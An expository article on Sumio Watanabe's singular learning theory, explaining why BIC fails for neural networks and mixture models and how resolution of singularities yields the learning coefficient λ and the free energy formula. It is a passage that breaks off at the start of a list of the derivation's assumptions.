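# Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory: resolution of singularities and the free energy formula

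## Why does classical large-sample statistics fail for neural networks and mixture models?

Singular learning theory is a large-sample theory of Bayesian inference that Sumio Watanabe has developed since the late 1990s. It covers statistical models in which many different parameter settings give exactly the same probability distribution. Neural networks are models of this kind, and so are mixture models, which describe a population as a blend of several simpler ones. Classical statistics predicts much of a model's large-sample behaviour from its number of parameters alone. These predictions are wrong for such models, and Watanabe corrected them using Heisuke Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a theorem from algebraic geometry. His central result is a formula for the free energy, a quantity statisticians use to compare models. The classical formula contains the term (d/2) log n, where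 d is the number of parameters and n is the sample size. Watanabe's formula replaces d/2 with a number λ, which is often smaller.

### Losses, posterior and free energy

Suppose that n observations X_1, ..., X_n come independently from a distribution q. The modeller does not know q, the true distribution, and proposes a model: a family of densities p(x|w), one for each value of a parameter w, which is a list of d real numbers from some closed and bounded region. A prior φ(w), itself a probability density, expresses which parameters the modeller finds plausible before seeing data. The empirical loss measures how badly a given w fits the sample,

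L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(X_i|w),

with natural logarithms here and throughout. The expected loss, L(w) = −∫ q(x) log p(x|w) dx, is the same average taken over the true distribution.

Let w_0 be any parameter that minimizes L. The excess loss K(w) = L(w) − L(w_0) is never negative, and the optimal set W_0 contains every parameter at which K is zero, of which there may be many. In *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, Watanabe (2022) calls the true distribution q realizable when some parameter reproduces it exactly, so that q(x) = p(x|w_0). K(w) is then the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q(x) to p(x|w), the integral of q log(q/p), which is zero only when the two distributions agree.

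Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior density proportional to φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)). The constant that normalises it is the marginal likelihood, the probability density that model and prior together give to the data, and the free energy is minus its logarithm:

F_n = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)) dw.

The name comes from statistical mechanics, where an integral of the same form is the partition function of a physical system (Watanabe, 2024, *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*).

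If two models are equally probable beforehand, the data favour the one with the lower free energy, at odds equal to the exponential of the difference, so a gap of 3 gives odds of about 20 to 1. The comparison makes sense even for someone who believes neither model, because the expected value of F_n is n times the entropy of q, which is the same for every model, plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution of the whole sample to the marginal likelihood. F_n is also the total loss from predicting each observation from the ones before it, so each new observation raises it on average by the entropy plus the expected generalization error. The generalization error is the divergence from the true distribution to the Bayesian predictive distribution (the average of p(x|w) over the posterior). Even so, Watanabe warns that the model with the lowest F_n need not have the lowest generalization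 error.

### The regular case and BIC

In Watanabe's usage a true distribution is regular for a model if the optimal set is a single point w_0 and the Hessian of L there, its matrix of second derivatives, is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upward in every direction. Any other case is singular. The words thus describe a model and a truth together. Other writers attach them to the model alone: *The Loss Kernel* (2025) calls a model regular at a parameter w when the Fisher information matrix is positive definite at w, whatever the truth may be. That matrix is

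I(w) = ∫ p(x|w) ∇log p(x|w) ∇log p(x|w)ᵀ dx,

and it records how quickly the distribution changes as w moves. A direction in which I(w) is zero is one in which the distribution does not change to first order. If the truth is realizable, I(w_0) is also the Hessian of K at w_0, so the two usages mostly differ in whether one asks about the optima or about the whole parameter space.

For the regular case there is an old recipe for the free energy, the Laplace approximation. As n grows, exp(−nL_n(w)) becomes negligible except close to w_0. In that small region one expands L_n to second order around its minimum ŵ, the maximum likelihood estimate:

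nL_n(w) ≈ nL_n(ŵ) + (n/2)(w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ),

where H is the Hessian at w_0. The prior hardly varies over so small a region and comes out of the integral as a constant. What remains is a Gaussian integral with the value (2π/n)^(d/2) (det H)^(−1/2), and taking minus the logarithm gives

F_n ≈ nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n − (d/2) log 2π + (1/2) log det H − log φ(w_0).

The last three terms do not depend on n. Replacing ŵ by w_0 in the leading term changes it by a random amount that stays bounded as n grows, so

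F_n = nL_n(w_0) + (d/2) log n + O_p(1),

where O_p(1) stands for everything that stays bounded in probability. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the geometric reading. The posterior concentrates in a ball of radius about n^(−1/2), the prior volume of such a ball is about n^(−d/2), and minus the logarithm of that volume is (d/2) log n. At n = 10,000 every additional parameter adds about 4.6 to the free energy, and has to earn it back through a better fit.

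The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, consists of the terms in this expression that a modeller can compute, nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n (many textbooks double it). Computing it requires neither an integral nor a prior, which explains much of its popularity. But the derivation divides by the square root of det H, so it is valid only if the Hessian H has no flat directions.

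### Two small models with flat directions

Take a neural network with one input and one hidden unit, y = a tanh(bx) + ε, where ε is standard normal noise, and suppose that the true function is zero, so y is pure noise. The excess loss is K(a,b) = (1/2) a² E[tanh²(bx)]. Unless x is always zero, this loss vanishes exactly when a = 0 or b = 0, so the optimal set is the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, treat the same network with several inputs and find the same structure.

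The mixture (1−a)N(0,1) + aN(b,1) describes a population in which a share a has mean b and everyone else has mean zero. Let the truth be N(0,1). Dividing the model's density by the true one gives

1 + a(exp(bx − b²/2) − 1),

and this equals one for every x exactly when ab = 0. The optimal set is again the pair of axes, cut off by the requirement that a lie between 0 and 1.

The Fisher matrices follow from differentiating the log density. For the network the derivatives at an optimal point are ε tanh(bx) with respect to a, and εax(1 − tanh²(bx)) with respect to b. On either axis one of the two is identically zero, so each matrix has at most one non-zero entry:

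| Point on the optimal set | Network | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0, a ≠ 0 | a² E[x²], in the b direction | a², in the b direction |
| a = 0, b ≠ 0 | E[tanh²(bx)], in the a direction | exp(b²) − 1, in the a direction |
| a = b = 0 | none | none |

The rank is one along the axes and zero at the origin. Near the origin K behaves like a constant times a²b² in both models, with no second-order terms at all. Kariya and Watanabe (2018), in *Asymptotic Analysis of the Bayesian Likelihood Ratio for Testing Homogeneity*, show how this looks from the side of the data. For b of order n^(−1/2), the logarithm of the likelihood at (a,b) relative to the likelihood under N(0,1) is approximately

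−(n/2) a²b² + √n ab ξ_n,

where ξ_n, the sum of the observations divided by √n, is standard normal. Only the product ab appears, so a sample carries information about the product and almost none about its factors.

For such a Hessian, det H is zero, so the Laplace formula gives an approximate free energy of minus infinity. Using the Gaussian integral only across the axis b = 0 and integrating along the axis separately does not fix this. For the mixture, the integral over b at a fixed a gives √(2π/n)/a, and the integral of this over a diverges at a = 0, where the axes cross. Away from the crossing, dropping a parameter would have handled the flat direction.

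The same two models do not have this problem with other true distributions. If the true mixture is 0.7N(0,1) + 0.3N(2,1), the optimal set is the single point (0.3, 2), the Hessian there is positive definite, and the Laplace formula holds with d = 2. If the true regression function is tanh(x), the network has two optima, (1,1) and (−1,−1), because tanh is an odd function. This case is singular under the strict definition, but in practice one applies the Laplace approximation at each optimum and adds the results, and the second optimum affects only the bounded term.

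Even when the true parameter is not singular, the regular formula can require a very large n to be accurate. Suppose the true mixture has a = b = 0.1. Its divergence from N(0,1) is about 0.00005, so the expected log likelihood difference over a thousand observations is only 0.05. A sample of that size cannot distinguish the truth from N(0,1), and the posterior still spreads out along the axes. With a million observations, the difference is 50. Amari and colleagues therefore accept the classical theory only when the truth is sufficiently far from the singular points, and Watanabe and Amari, in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, studied true parameters that lie off the singularities.

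Larger models contain smaller ones as special cases. If a network has one more hidden unit than the truth requires, the extra unit behaves much like a tanh(bx), which vanishes when either a or b is zero. Similarly, an extra mixture component is redundant if its share is zero or its mean coincides with another component's. Watanabe also lists hidden Markov models, matrix factorizations and Boltzmann machines as singular models. He writes that in deep learning, the rank of the Hessian near the trained parameter is generally far smaller than d, the number of parameters.

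### Early encounters with the failure

Statisticians first met the problem in hypothesis tests. Samuel Wilks had shown in 1938 that, for regular models, twice the maximised log likelihood ratio follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples. *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models* (Shi and Drton, 2024) reports that John Wolfe had abandoned this approximation for normal mixtures around 1970 because of simulations. For the mixture above, J. A. Hartigan showed in 1985 that a quadratic approximation to the test statistic tends to infinity when the data come from N(0,1), and he conjectured that the statistic itself grows like log log n. Peter Bickel and Herman Chernoff proved part of this conjecture in 1993, and Xin Liu and Yongzhao Shao completed the proof in 2004.

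The statistic grows because b is free on the axis a = 0. Each value of b gives a separate test for a small group with that mean, and tests at well-separated values of b are nearly independent. The statistic is the maximum over these tests, and a larger sample allows more nearly independent ones. The review *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) ties the divergence to unbounded means. If the modeller bounds b in advance, the divergence disappears, though the limit is still not the usual chi-squared. The divergence is also extremely slow, since log log n is only 2.6 at a million observations, so simulations could hardly have settled the question.

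Amari and colleagues credit Katsuyuki Hagiwara, Naohiro Toda and Shiro Usui with first noticing the problem in neural networks, in 1993. The three had tried to choose a network's size with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which estimates prediction error by adding a penalty for each parameter to the training loss. AIC worked badly, and they traced the failure to the model's singular structure.

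BIC may still select the right model in singular cases. *Consistent estimation of the architecture of multilayer perceptrons* (2008) proves that a suitable information criterion finds the true number of hidden units as n grows, even though the Fisher matrix is not invertible when the network has too many. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) proves a similar theorem, under explicit assumptions, for factor analysis, where a few hidden variables account for the correlations among many observed ones. But in singular models BIC is no longer a valid approximation to F_n, so differences in BIC can't be interpreted as odds. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) warn in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* that this can lead to erroneous model choices.

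### Watanabe's two obstacles

Replacing the Laplace approximation requires evaluating the integral in F_n directly, and Watanabe identifies two obstacles to this. The first is geometric. Near W_0, no positive definite quadratic form approximates the excess loss, so it is hard to measure the prior volume of the near-optimal parameters, those with K(w) ≤ ε, as ε shrinks. In the regular case they fill an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). For K = a²b² on the square where a and b run from −1 to 1, Levine instead gives an area of order ε^(1/2) log(1/ε). At ε = 0.0001 the near-optimal region covers 5.6 per cent of the square, about 700 times as much as it would for K = a² + b². School calculus is enough to find the area in this example because the optimal set is two crossing lines. In a network with thousands of parameters, the optimal set can consist of many surfaces that meet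 and cross, and nobody can find the volume by inspection.

The other obstacle is probabilistic. The sample version of the excess loss, K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w_0), fluctuates around K(w), and the size of the fluctuation shrinks as w approaches W_0. Watanabe scales it accordingly:

K_n(w) = K(w) − √(K(w)/n) ξ_n(w).

The normalised fluctuation ξ_n(w) converges to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values are jointly normal, away from W_0, but on W_0 it is 0/0. In the mixture, if a > 0 is fixed and b approaches zero from above, ξ_n(w) tends to √2 times the sum of the observations divided by √n. If b approaches from below, the limit is the negative of this, so no single value at b = 0 matches both limits. The quotient is also 0/0 at the single optimum of a regular model, but the quadratic expansion there makes it unnecessary to assign a value. In a singular model, the posterior concentrates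 around a whole set of such points, and the limit of F_n depends on the fluctuation there. Hironaka's theorem supplies a change of variables w = g(u) that removes both obstacles.

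## How does resolution of singularities produce the learning coefficient?

Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a suitable change of variables turns any polynomial into a product of powers of coordinates. In the abstract of his lecture *How to resolve singularities?*, he describes the task this way and builds the change of variables from a finite sequence of elementary steps called blow-ups. The theorem also holds for analytic functions, those with a convergent power series around every point, which is the form statistics needs. Once the excess loss K is a product of powers, we can measure the near-optimal region using only one-variable calculus.

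### The theorem and the definition of λ

Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*, states the theorem as follows. If K is analytic, there is a d-dimensional space and an analytic map w = g(u) from it to the parameter region. Finitely many charts, each with its own coordinates u_1, ..., u_d, cover the space, and in each chart near the optimal set

K(g(u)) = u_1^(2k_1) ... u_d^(2k_d),

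φ(g(u)) |g'(u)| = b(u) |u_1^(h_1) ... u_d^(h_d)|.

The first line is the normal crossing form. At least one k_j is positive, and the exponents are even because K is never negative. In the second line, |g'(u)| is the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant, which is the factor by which g stretches volume. The h_j are non-negative integers, and b(u) is strictly positive. The map g is proper, meaning that the points it sends into any closed and bounded set form a closed and bounded set, so finitely many charts suffice. It is one-to-one away from the optimal set W_0, but a curve or surface of values u can correspond to a single w in W_0.

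Watanabe then defines the learning coefficient and its multiplicity by

λ = the minimum of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and all charts,

m = the largest number of coordinates that attain this minimum in one chart.

A coordinate with k_j = 0 counts as having an infinite ratio. Since the exponents are integers, λ is a rational number.

The ratio (h+1)/(2k) comes from a calculation with one coordinate. If K = u^(2k) and the prior density near zero is proportional to |u|^h, then K ≤ ε means |u| ≤ ε^(1/(2k)), and the prior mass of that interval is proportional to ε^((h+1)/(2k)). A larger k makes the loss flatter near zero and the interval wider, while a larger h puts less prior mass near zero. When coordinates give different exponents, the smallest one leaves the most mass as ε shrinks, so the learning coefficient is the smallest ratio.

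### Three examples in the plane

Blowing up the origin of the plane replaces the point with the set of all directions through it. In the first chart, a = u and b = uv, so v is the slope b/a. Every point with u = 0 maps to the origin, but lines of different slope that met there now cross u = 0 at different points. The vertical line has no finite slope, so it needs a second chart, with a = uv and b = v. The Jacobian is |u| in the first chart and |v| in the second. The prior is positive in all three examples, so the h_j come from the Jacobian alone.

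The function K = a² + b² is a regular case. The substitution gives K = u²(1 + v²). The factor 1 + v² is never zero, and rescaling u by its square root leaves K = u², with a density of order |u|. So k = 1 and h = 1, the ratio is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and the other chart gives the same ratio by symmetry. Therefore λ = 1 = d/2 and m = 1, which agrees with BIC. With d squares, h becomes d − 1 and λ becomes d/2. Saito (2007), in *On real log canonical thresholds*, shows that one blow-up is also enough whenever the lowest-order part of K vanishes only at the origin. If that part has degree r, then λ = d/r, which is 1/2 for a⁴ + b⁴.

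Near the origin, the loss for both the tanh network and the two-component mixture is K = a²b² up to a positive factor. This form needs no blow-up. Both coordinates have k = 1 and h = 0, so each has the ratio 1/2, which gives λ = 1/2. Both coordinates are in the same chart, so m = 2.

The last example is harder. The model is N(a² − b³, 1) and the truth is N(0,1), so K = (1/2)(a² − b³)². The optimal set is the curve a² = b³, which is smooth except for a sharp point at the origin, a cusp. Three blow-ups resolve it:

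- With a = uv, b = v, the mean a² − b³ becomes v²(u² − v) and the Jacobian is |v|. The cusp has opened into the parabola v = u², but the parabola touches the line v = 0 without crossing it.
- With u = s, v = st, the mean becomes s³t²(s − t), and the Jacobian accumulated so far is |s²t|. Three lines now pass through one point, and two coordinates can describe only two of them.
- With s = p, t = pq, the mean becomes p⁶q²(1 − q) and the Jacobian |p⁴q|. No more than two lines meet anywhere.

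The three steps together amount to the substitution a = p³q, b = p²q. The excess loss is then (1/2)p¹²q⁴(1 − q)², and one can read off the ratios. The line s = 0 from the middle step appears in the other chart of the last blow-up.

| Where K vanishes after resolution | Exponent in K | Exponent in the Jacobian | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line created by the first blow-up (q = 0) | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Line created by the second blow-up (s = 0) | 6 | 2 | 1/2 |
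| Line created by the third blow-up (p = 0) | 12 | 4 | 5/12 |
| The original curve (q = 1) | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Only one line attains the minimum, so λ = 5/12 and m = 1. *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* (Jaudon, 2026) gives a threshold of 5/6 for y² − x³, which agrees with this value because squaring a function halves its threshold.

A rough estimate of areas explains the number. Along the smooth part of the curve, the parameters with K ≤ ε form a strip whose width is proportional to ε^(1/2). At the cusp, a² and b³ can each be as large as about ε^(1/2), so a ranges over a length of order ε^(1/4) and b over one of order ε^(1/6). The area of that patch is of order ε^(5/12), which exceeds the area of the strip once ε is small enough. The ratio of the two powers, ε^(−1/12), grows slowly as ε shrinks and is only about 2 at ε = 0.0001 and 10 at ε = 10^(−12).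 The cusp therefore determines λ, whereas the dimension of the optimal set, which is one, would by itself suggest 1/2.

More generally, Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves that λ for a region is the minimum of the local learning coefficients, which are the values of λ computed in small neighbourhoods of the region's points. In the cusp model, the local coefficient is 1/2 at every smooth point of the curve and 5/12 at the origin. Finding the minimizing point in a large model is itself difficult. Lin conjectures that, for a positive prior, the minimum always occurs at a point where the function vanishes to the highest order.

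### Prior volume and the zeta function

Two other descriptions of λ and m make no mention of charts. One uses the prior mass V(ε) of the parameters with K(w) ≤ ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some positive constant c. The exponent is d/2 in a regular model, so 2λ takes the place of the number of parameters, and Watanabe accordingly calls λ a generalized dimension. The free energy formula rests on this volume law.

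The other description uses the zeta function of the model,

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw.

The integral converges when z has a positive real part. For negative z, the integrand goes to infinity near W_0, and the integral diverges when z is sufficiently negative. The function defined by the integral still has a unique analytic continuation to the whole complex plane except at its poles, which are all negative rational numbers. The largest pole is −λ, and its order is m.

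To see why the two descriptions agree, let v(t) be the derivative of V(t), the density of prior mass at loss level t. Grouping parameters by their loss gives

ζ(z) = ∫ t^z v(t) dt,

which is the Mellin transform of v. If v(t) = t^(λ−1)(log 1/t)^(m−1) for t between 0 and 1, the integral equals (m−1)!/(z+λ)^m. A power of t in the density thus becomes the position of a pole, and the power of the logarithm sets its order. The inverse transform leads from the poles back to the volume.

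The resolution map then identifies the pole. In each chart the leading part of ζ(z) splits into one-variable integrals of the form

∫ u^(2kz+h) du = 1/(2kz + h + 1), taken from 0 to 1,

and each has a pole at z = −(h+1)/(2k). When m coordinates share the same ratio, their factors multiply into a pole of order m. The function b(u) does not disturb this. Watanabe splits it into its value where the m decisive coordinates are zero and a remainder that vanishes there, and the remainder can only produce poles further left or of lower order. Nor can contributions from different charts cancel at −λ, because all the leading coefficients are positive.

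For K = a²b² with a uniform prior on the square [−1, 1]², the zeta function is 1/(2z+1)², which has a double pole at z = −1/2. The volume function is V(ε) = ε^(1/2)(1 + (1/2) log(1/ε)).

Most of this mathematics is older than its use in statistics. Watanabe credits Israel Gelfand with introducing the zeta function. Michael Atiyah used Hironaka's theorem in 1970 to continue it analytically, by the chart-by-chart integration above. Joseph Bernstein found a route that needs no resolution. It uses a differential operator D, whose coefficients may depend on z, and a polynomial B(z), now called the Bernstein-Sato polynomial, such that

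D K^(z+1) = B(z) K^z.

For K = w², the operator D is the second derivative, and B(z) = (2z+2)(2z+1). Integration by parts moves D onto the prior and expresses ζ(z) as an integral containing K^(z+1), divided by B(z). The new integral converges one unit further to the left, and one can repeat the step indefinitely. In *On the divisorial geometry of volume asymptotics of sublevel sets*, Grulha (2026) also names Alexander Varchenko and Jun-ichi Igusa among the originators of the volume expansions. Watanabe added the proof, in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, that these two numbers govern the free energy of a singular model and that resolution of singularities can compute them.

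### Why the choice of resolution does not matter

A given K has infinitely many resolutions, and different ones produce different lists of ratios. But V(ε) depends only on K and φ, so every resolution must lead to the same λ and m. One can also watch this happen. Suppose two coordinates in a chart have ratios (h_1+1)/(2k_1) and (h_2+1)/(2k_2), and someone needlessly blows up the point where they cross. The new line has the ratio

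(h_1 + h_2 + 2)/(2k_1 + 2k_2),

which always lies between the two old ones, so it cannot lower the minimum. For a²b² it is 2/4, again 1/2, and m remains 2. Grulha makes the same point about extra blow-ups in the complex setting.

Replacing one positive prior with another changes volumes by at most a bounded factor, so λ stays the same. A smooth reparameterization with a smooth inverse also preserves λ, provided the prior is transformed along with the parameter. The exercise set *Singular learning theory* includes an example in which the inverse is not smooth. The model N(w³, 1) contains the same distributions as N(w, 1), but if the truth is N(0, 1), then K = (1/2)w⁶ and λ is 1/6 instead of 1/2. A flat prior on w gives the mean μ = w³ a density proportional to |μ|^(−2/3) near zero, which concentrates mass there. So λ depends on the loss and the prior together, and the set of distributions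 in the model is not enough to determine it.

Jeffreys' prior has the opposite effect. It is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, so it vanishes at the singular points, which raises the exponents h_j. Watanabe shows in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* that λ is then at least d/2.

### Rules for calculating λ

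Few people resolve the singularities of a large model from scratch. They usually simplify the problem first with a handful of rules, most of which follow from comparing volumes.

If K_1 ≤ cK_2 for some positive constant c and the prior is the same, then the near-optimal region of K_1 is at least as large as that of K_2, up to the constant, so λ_1 ≤ λ_2. Multiplying K by a positive constant therefore doesn't change λ. Near an optimal point inside the parameter region, K is at most a constant times the squared distance to that point, so λ is at most d/2 if the prior is positive there. For the cusp, (a² − b³)² ≤ 2(a⁴ + b⁶), so its λ is at most that of a⁴ + b⁶.

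**Sums and products in separate variables.** Suppose K = K_1 + K_2, where the two terms share no parameters and the prior is a product. The region K ≤ ε contains the region where K_1 and K_2 are both at most ε/2, and lies inside the region where both are at most ε. Its volume is therefore between V_1(ε/2)V_2(ε/2) and V_1(ε)V_2(ε), which gives λ = λ_1 + λ_2 and m = m_1 + m_2 − 1. For a⁴ + b⁶, λ = 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12, the same value as for the cusp. If K is instead the product K_1K_2, the zeta functions multiply, and λ is the smaller of λ_1 and λ_2. When λ_1 and λ_2 are equal, the multiplicities add, as they do for a²b².

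**Equal ideals.** K is often comparable to a sum of squares f_1² + ... + f_r². The ideal of the f_i is the set of all combinations c_1f_1 + ... + c_rf_r with analytic coefficients c_i. If g_1, ..., g_s generate the same ideal, then each g_j is such a combination, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the sum of the g_j² is at most a constant times the sum of the f_i². The reverse bound holds too, so the two sums have the same λ. For example, a and a + b² generate the same ideal as a and b², so a² + (a + b²)² has the same λ as a² + b⁴, which is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Lin applies this to models with finitely many outcomes. If every outcome has positive true probability q_i, then K is comparable near W_0 to the sum of (p_i(w) − q_i)², which has no logarithms and is a polynomial if the p_i are.

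Suppose the optimal set W_0 is smooth with codimension r, meaning that r independent directions lead out of it, and the Hessian of K is positive definite in those directions. Then K is comparable to a sum of r squares, so λ = r/2 and m = 1. For example, if the model is N(a + b, 1) and the true distribution is N(0, 1), the optimal set is a line in the plane and λ = 1/2. The same rule justifies dropping a redundant parameter of the tanh network away from the origin. At the origin, where the optimal set crosses itself, λ is still 1/2 but m rises to 2.

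When the rules don't produce a complete resolution, a partial one still gives an upper bound for λ, because λ is the minimum of all the ratios and so can't exceed any ratio already found. Watanabe uses this to bound λ for neural networks without fully resolving their singularities.

At the boundary of the parameter region, the threshold can also depend on the region's shape. Lin gives the example of the function xy² near the origin. Its threshold is 1/2 on the wedge 0 ≤ y ≤ x but 2/3 on the wedge 0 ≤ x ≤ y, because the second wedge touches the line y = 0, where the function is flattest, only at a single point. This matters in practice because the parameters of a smaller model often lie on the boundary of a larger one.

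### Real and complex thresholds

Geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold of K, but most of their results concern the complex version, where the variables can take complex values. Grulha warns that the two thresholds are not always equal, and that their usual conventions also differ by a factor of two, because the complex definition tests whether |f|^(−2s) has a finite integral and the real definition uses |f|^(−s).

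For the function a² + b² + c², Jaudon computes a real threshold of 3/2 and a complex threshold of 1. Over the real numbers the function vanishes only at the origin, and one blow-up gives the ratio 3/2. Over the complex numbers it vanishes on a cone, which contributes a ratio of 1, but after the blow-up the cone has no real points, so it does not affect the real threshold. In a paper answering questions from Watanabe, Saito proves that the real threshold is never below the complex one. The gap can be large, because the complex threshold of a single function never exceeds 1, while a regular model with a hundred parameters has a real threshold of λ = 50.

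The same caution applies to Bernstein's polynomial, whose largest root is minus the complex threshold. For a² + b² + c², the roots are −1 and −3/2, and −λ equals the smaller root, −3/2.

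## How is the free energy formula derived, and when does it hold?

The marginal likelihood is an integral over all parameters, but when n is large, only those with a small excess loss contribute much. The volume law V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) therefore determines how fast the integral shrinks as n grows. The derivation is easiest in two steps, first with the expected excess loss K in place of its sample version K_n, and then with the sampling noise restored.

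### The calculation without noise

Taking the factor exp(−nL_n(w_0)) out of the marginal likelihood leaves the integral of exp(−nK_n(w))φ(w). Replace K_n by K and define

F_0(n) = −log ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw.

The exponential depends on w only through K, so we can group parameters by their excess loss. With v(t) again the density of prior mass at loss level t,

∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw = ∫ exp(−nt) v(t) dt,

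which is the Laplace transform of v. By the volume law, v(t) is close to a constant times t^(λ−1)(log 1/t)^(m−1) when t is small. Now substitute t = s/n. The powers of t contribute a factor n^(−λ), and log(1/t) becomes log n − log s, where log s is negligible for large n. The integral is therefore approximately

C n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) ∫ s^(λ−1) exp(−s) ds,

and the remaining integral is the constant Γ(λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives

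F_0(n) = λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1).

F_0(n) is roughly minus the logarithm of the prior mass of the region where K ≤ 1/n. For K = a²b² on the square and n = 10,000, this estimate gives 2.88, and the exact value is 3.01.

If the truth is realizable, this calculation already gives the average free energy up to a bounded term. In *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, Watanabe shows that

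F_0(n/2) − c_1 ≤ E[F_n] − nS ≤ F_0(n),

where S is the entropy of q and c_1 is a constant. The upper bound is an application of Jensen's inequality. Halving n changes F_0 by only about λ log 2, so the two bounds stay within a constant of each other. But a modeller has one sample, not an average over samples, and the formula for a single F_n requires the noise.

### Restoring the noise

The obstacle was that the normalised fluctuation ξ_n(w) is 0/0 on the optimal set. Let f(x,w) = log(p(x|w_0)/p(x|w)) be the log density ratio. Its expectation is K(w) and its sample average is K_n(w). Suppose that its second moment is at most a constant multiple of its mean:

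∫ q(x) f(x,w)² dx ≤ c_0 K(w).

Watanabe calls this condition relatively finite variance. After resolution, K(g(u)) = u^(2k), where u^k abbreviates the product u_1^(k_1) ... u_d^(k_d). The condition forces f² to vanish at least as fast as u^(2k), so f is divisible by u^k. That is, f(x,g(u)) = a(x,u)u^k for some function a that is analytic in u. In the original coordinates this division generally fails, because K need not have an analytic square root. Averaging over the sample gives what Watanabe calls the standard form,

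K_n(g(u)) = u^(2k) − u^k ξ_n(u)/√n,

with ξ_n(u) = (1/√n) Σ (u^k − a(X_i,u)).

The denominator no longer becomes zero. Each ξ_n(u) is a normalised sum of independent terms with mean zero. By the central limit theorem for random functions, ξ_n converges to a Gaussian process uniformly in u, including on the optimal set.

A regular model shows what the blow-up contributes. Let the data be pairs of independent normal variables with means a and b and variance 1, and let both true means be zero. Write A and B for the sums of the two coordinates divided by √n. In the original parameters,

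ξ_n = √2 (aA + bB)/√(a² + b²),

so the limit at the origin depends on the direction of approach. After the substitution a = u, b = uv, the function becomes √2 (A + vB)/√(1 + v²), which is smooth in the slope v. Each direction now has its own point, and so each limit has a place to go. In the two-component mixture the trouble was a change of sign across b = 0. There no blow-up is necessary: u^k changes sign with b, whereas √K does not, and the jump disappears.

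Inserting the standard form into the marginal likelihood gives, in each chart, the integral

∫ exp(−n u^(2k) + √n u^k ξ_n(u)) b(u) |u^h| du.

Cut the charts into pieces on which all coordinates are non-negative, and set t = n u^(2k). The exponent becomes −t + √t ξ_n(u), in which n no longer appears explicitly. The same volume calculation as before then produces the factor n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1), multiplied by a random integral,

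∫∫ t^(λ−1) exp(−t + √t ξ_n(u)) dt du*.

Here du* is a measure on the part of the resolved optimal set where the m coordinates that attain λ are zero. If R_n is minus the logarithm of this integral, summed over the charts that attain both λ and m, then

F_n = nL_n(w_0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + R_n + o_p(1),

where o_p(1) stands for a remainder that tends to zero in probability. The random term R_n converges in distribution, so it stays of order one.

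For the mixture with true distribution N(0,1) and a positive prior, we can calculate R_n by hand. Near the origin, the log likelihood depends on the product ab and on one standard normal variable z. Completing the square in ab gives R_n = constant − z²/2. The z²/2 term arises because the model can always fit a little of the noise in the data, which lowers the free energy by 1/2 on average.

### The size of the terms

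The first term, nL_n(w_0), is the loss of an optimal parameter on the sample. It is by far the largest term and fluctuates by amounts of order √n, but it is the same for all models that contain the truth, so it cancels in comparisons between them. The term λ log n is a penalty for the prior mass that lies too far from the optimal set, and −(m−1) log log n reduces that penalty when coordinates tie.

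For λ = 1/2, m = 2 and n = 10,000, the penalty is 4.61 − 2.22 = 2.39, compared with 9.21 for a regular model with two parameters. Both figures leave out the terms of order one, which are not small by comparison. With a uniform prior on the square, the exact noise-free values are 3.01 for K = a²b² and 9.45 for K = a² + b². The exact gap between the two models is 6.4, still close to the approximate gap of 6.8.

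### From free energy to generalization error

In symbols, the link between free energy and generalization error is

E[G_n] = E[F_(n+1)] − E[F_n] − S.

This identity holds for any model and any sample size, as Watanabe (2026) stresses in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*. If the truth is realizable, the difference between λ log(n+1) and λ log n is about λ/n, and the log log term changes by the smaller amount (m−1)/(n log n). This suggests an average generalization error of λ/n.

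This argument isn't a proof, though, because the expansion determines E[F_n] only up to a remainder. For example, a remainder of (−1)^n/√n would tend to zero, but its successive differences would be of order 1/√n, which is much larger than λ/n for large n. Watanabe therefore stated the law in 2000 only under the assumption that the generalization error has an asymptotic expansion.

The argument in Watanabe's 2022 review avoids differencing and works directly with the posterior. On the rescaled variable t = nK, integration by parts shows that a parameter drawn at random from the posterior has an average excess loss of λ/n plus a contribution from the noise. The Bayesian predictive distribution does better than such a random draw, because it averages the densities. The improvement is half the posterior variance of the log density ratio. A second integration by parts, this time over the Gaussian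 process, shows that the improvement and the noise contribution cancel on average. What remains is

E[G_n] = λ/n + o(1/n).

With λ = 1/2 and n = 10,000, the error is 0.00005, half that of a regular two-parameter model. The multiplicity does not affect the error at this order.

The same expansion gives an average training loss of L(w_0) + (λ − 2ν)/n. The singular fluctuation ν is half the limiting average of V_n, the sum over the sample of the posterior variances of log p(X_i|w). The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) is the training loss plus V_n/n. On average it matches the expected loss on new data up to o(1/n), and it can be computed without knowing λ or the true distribution.

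### The conditions

Besides independent observations, the derivation uses three assumptions:

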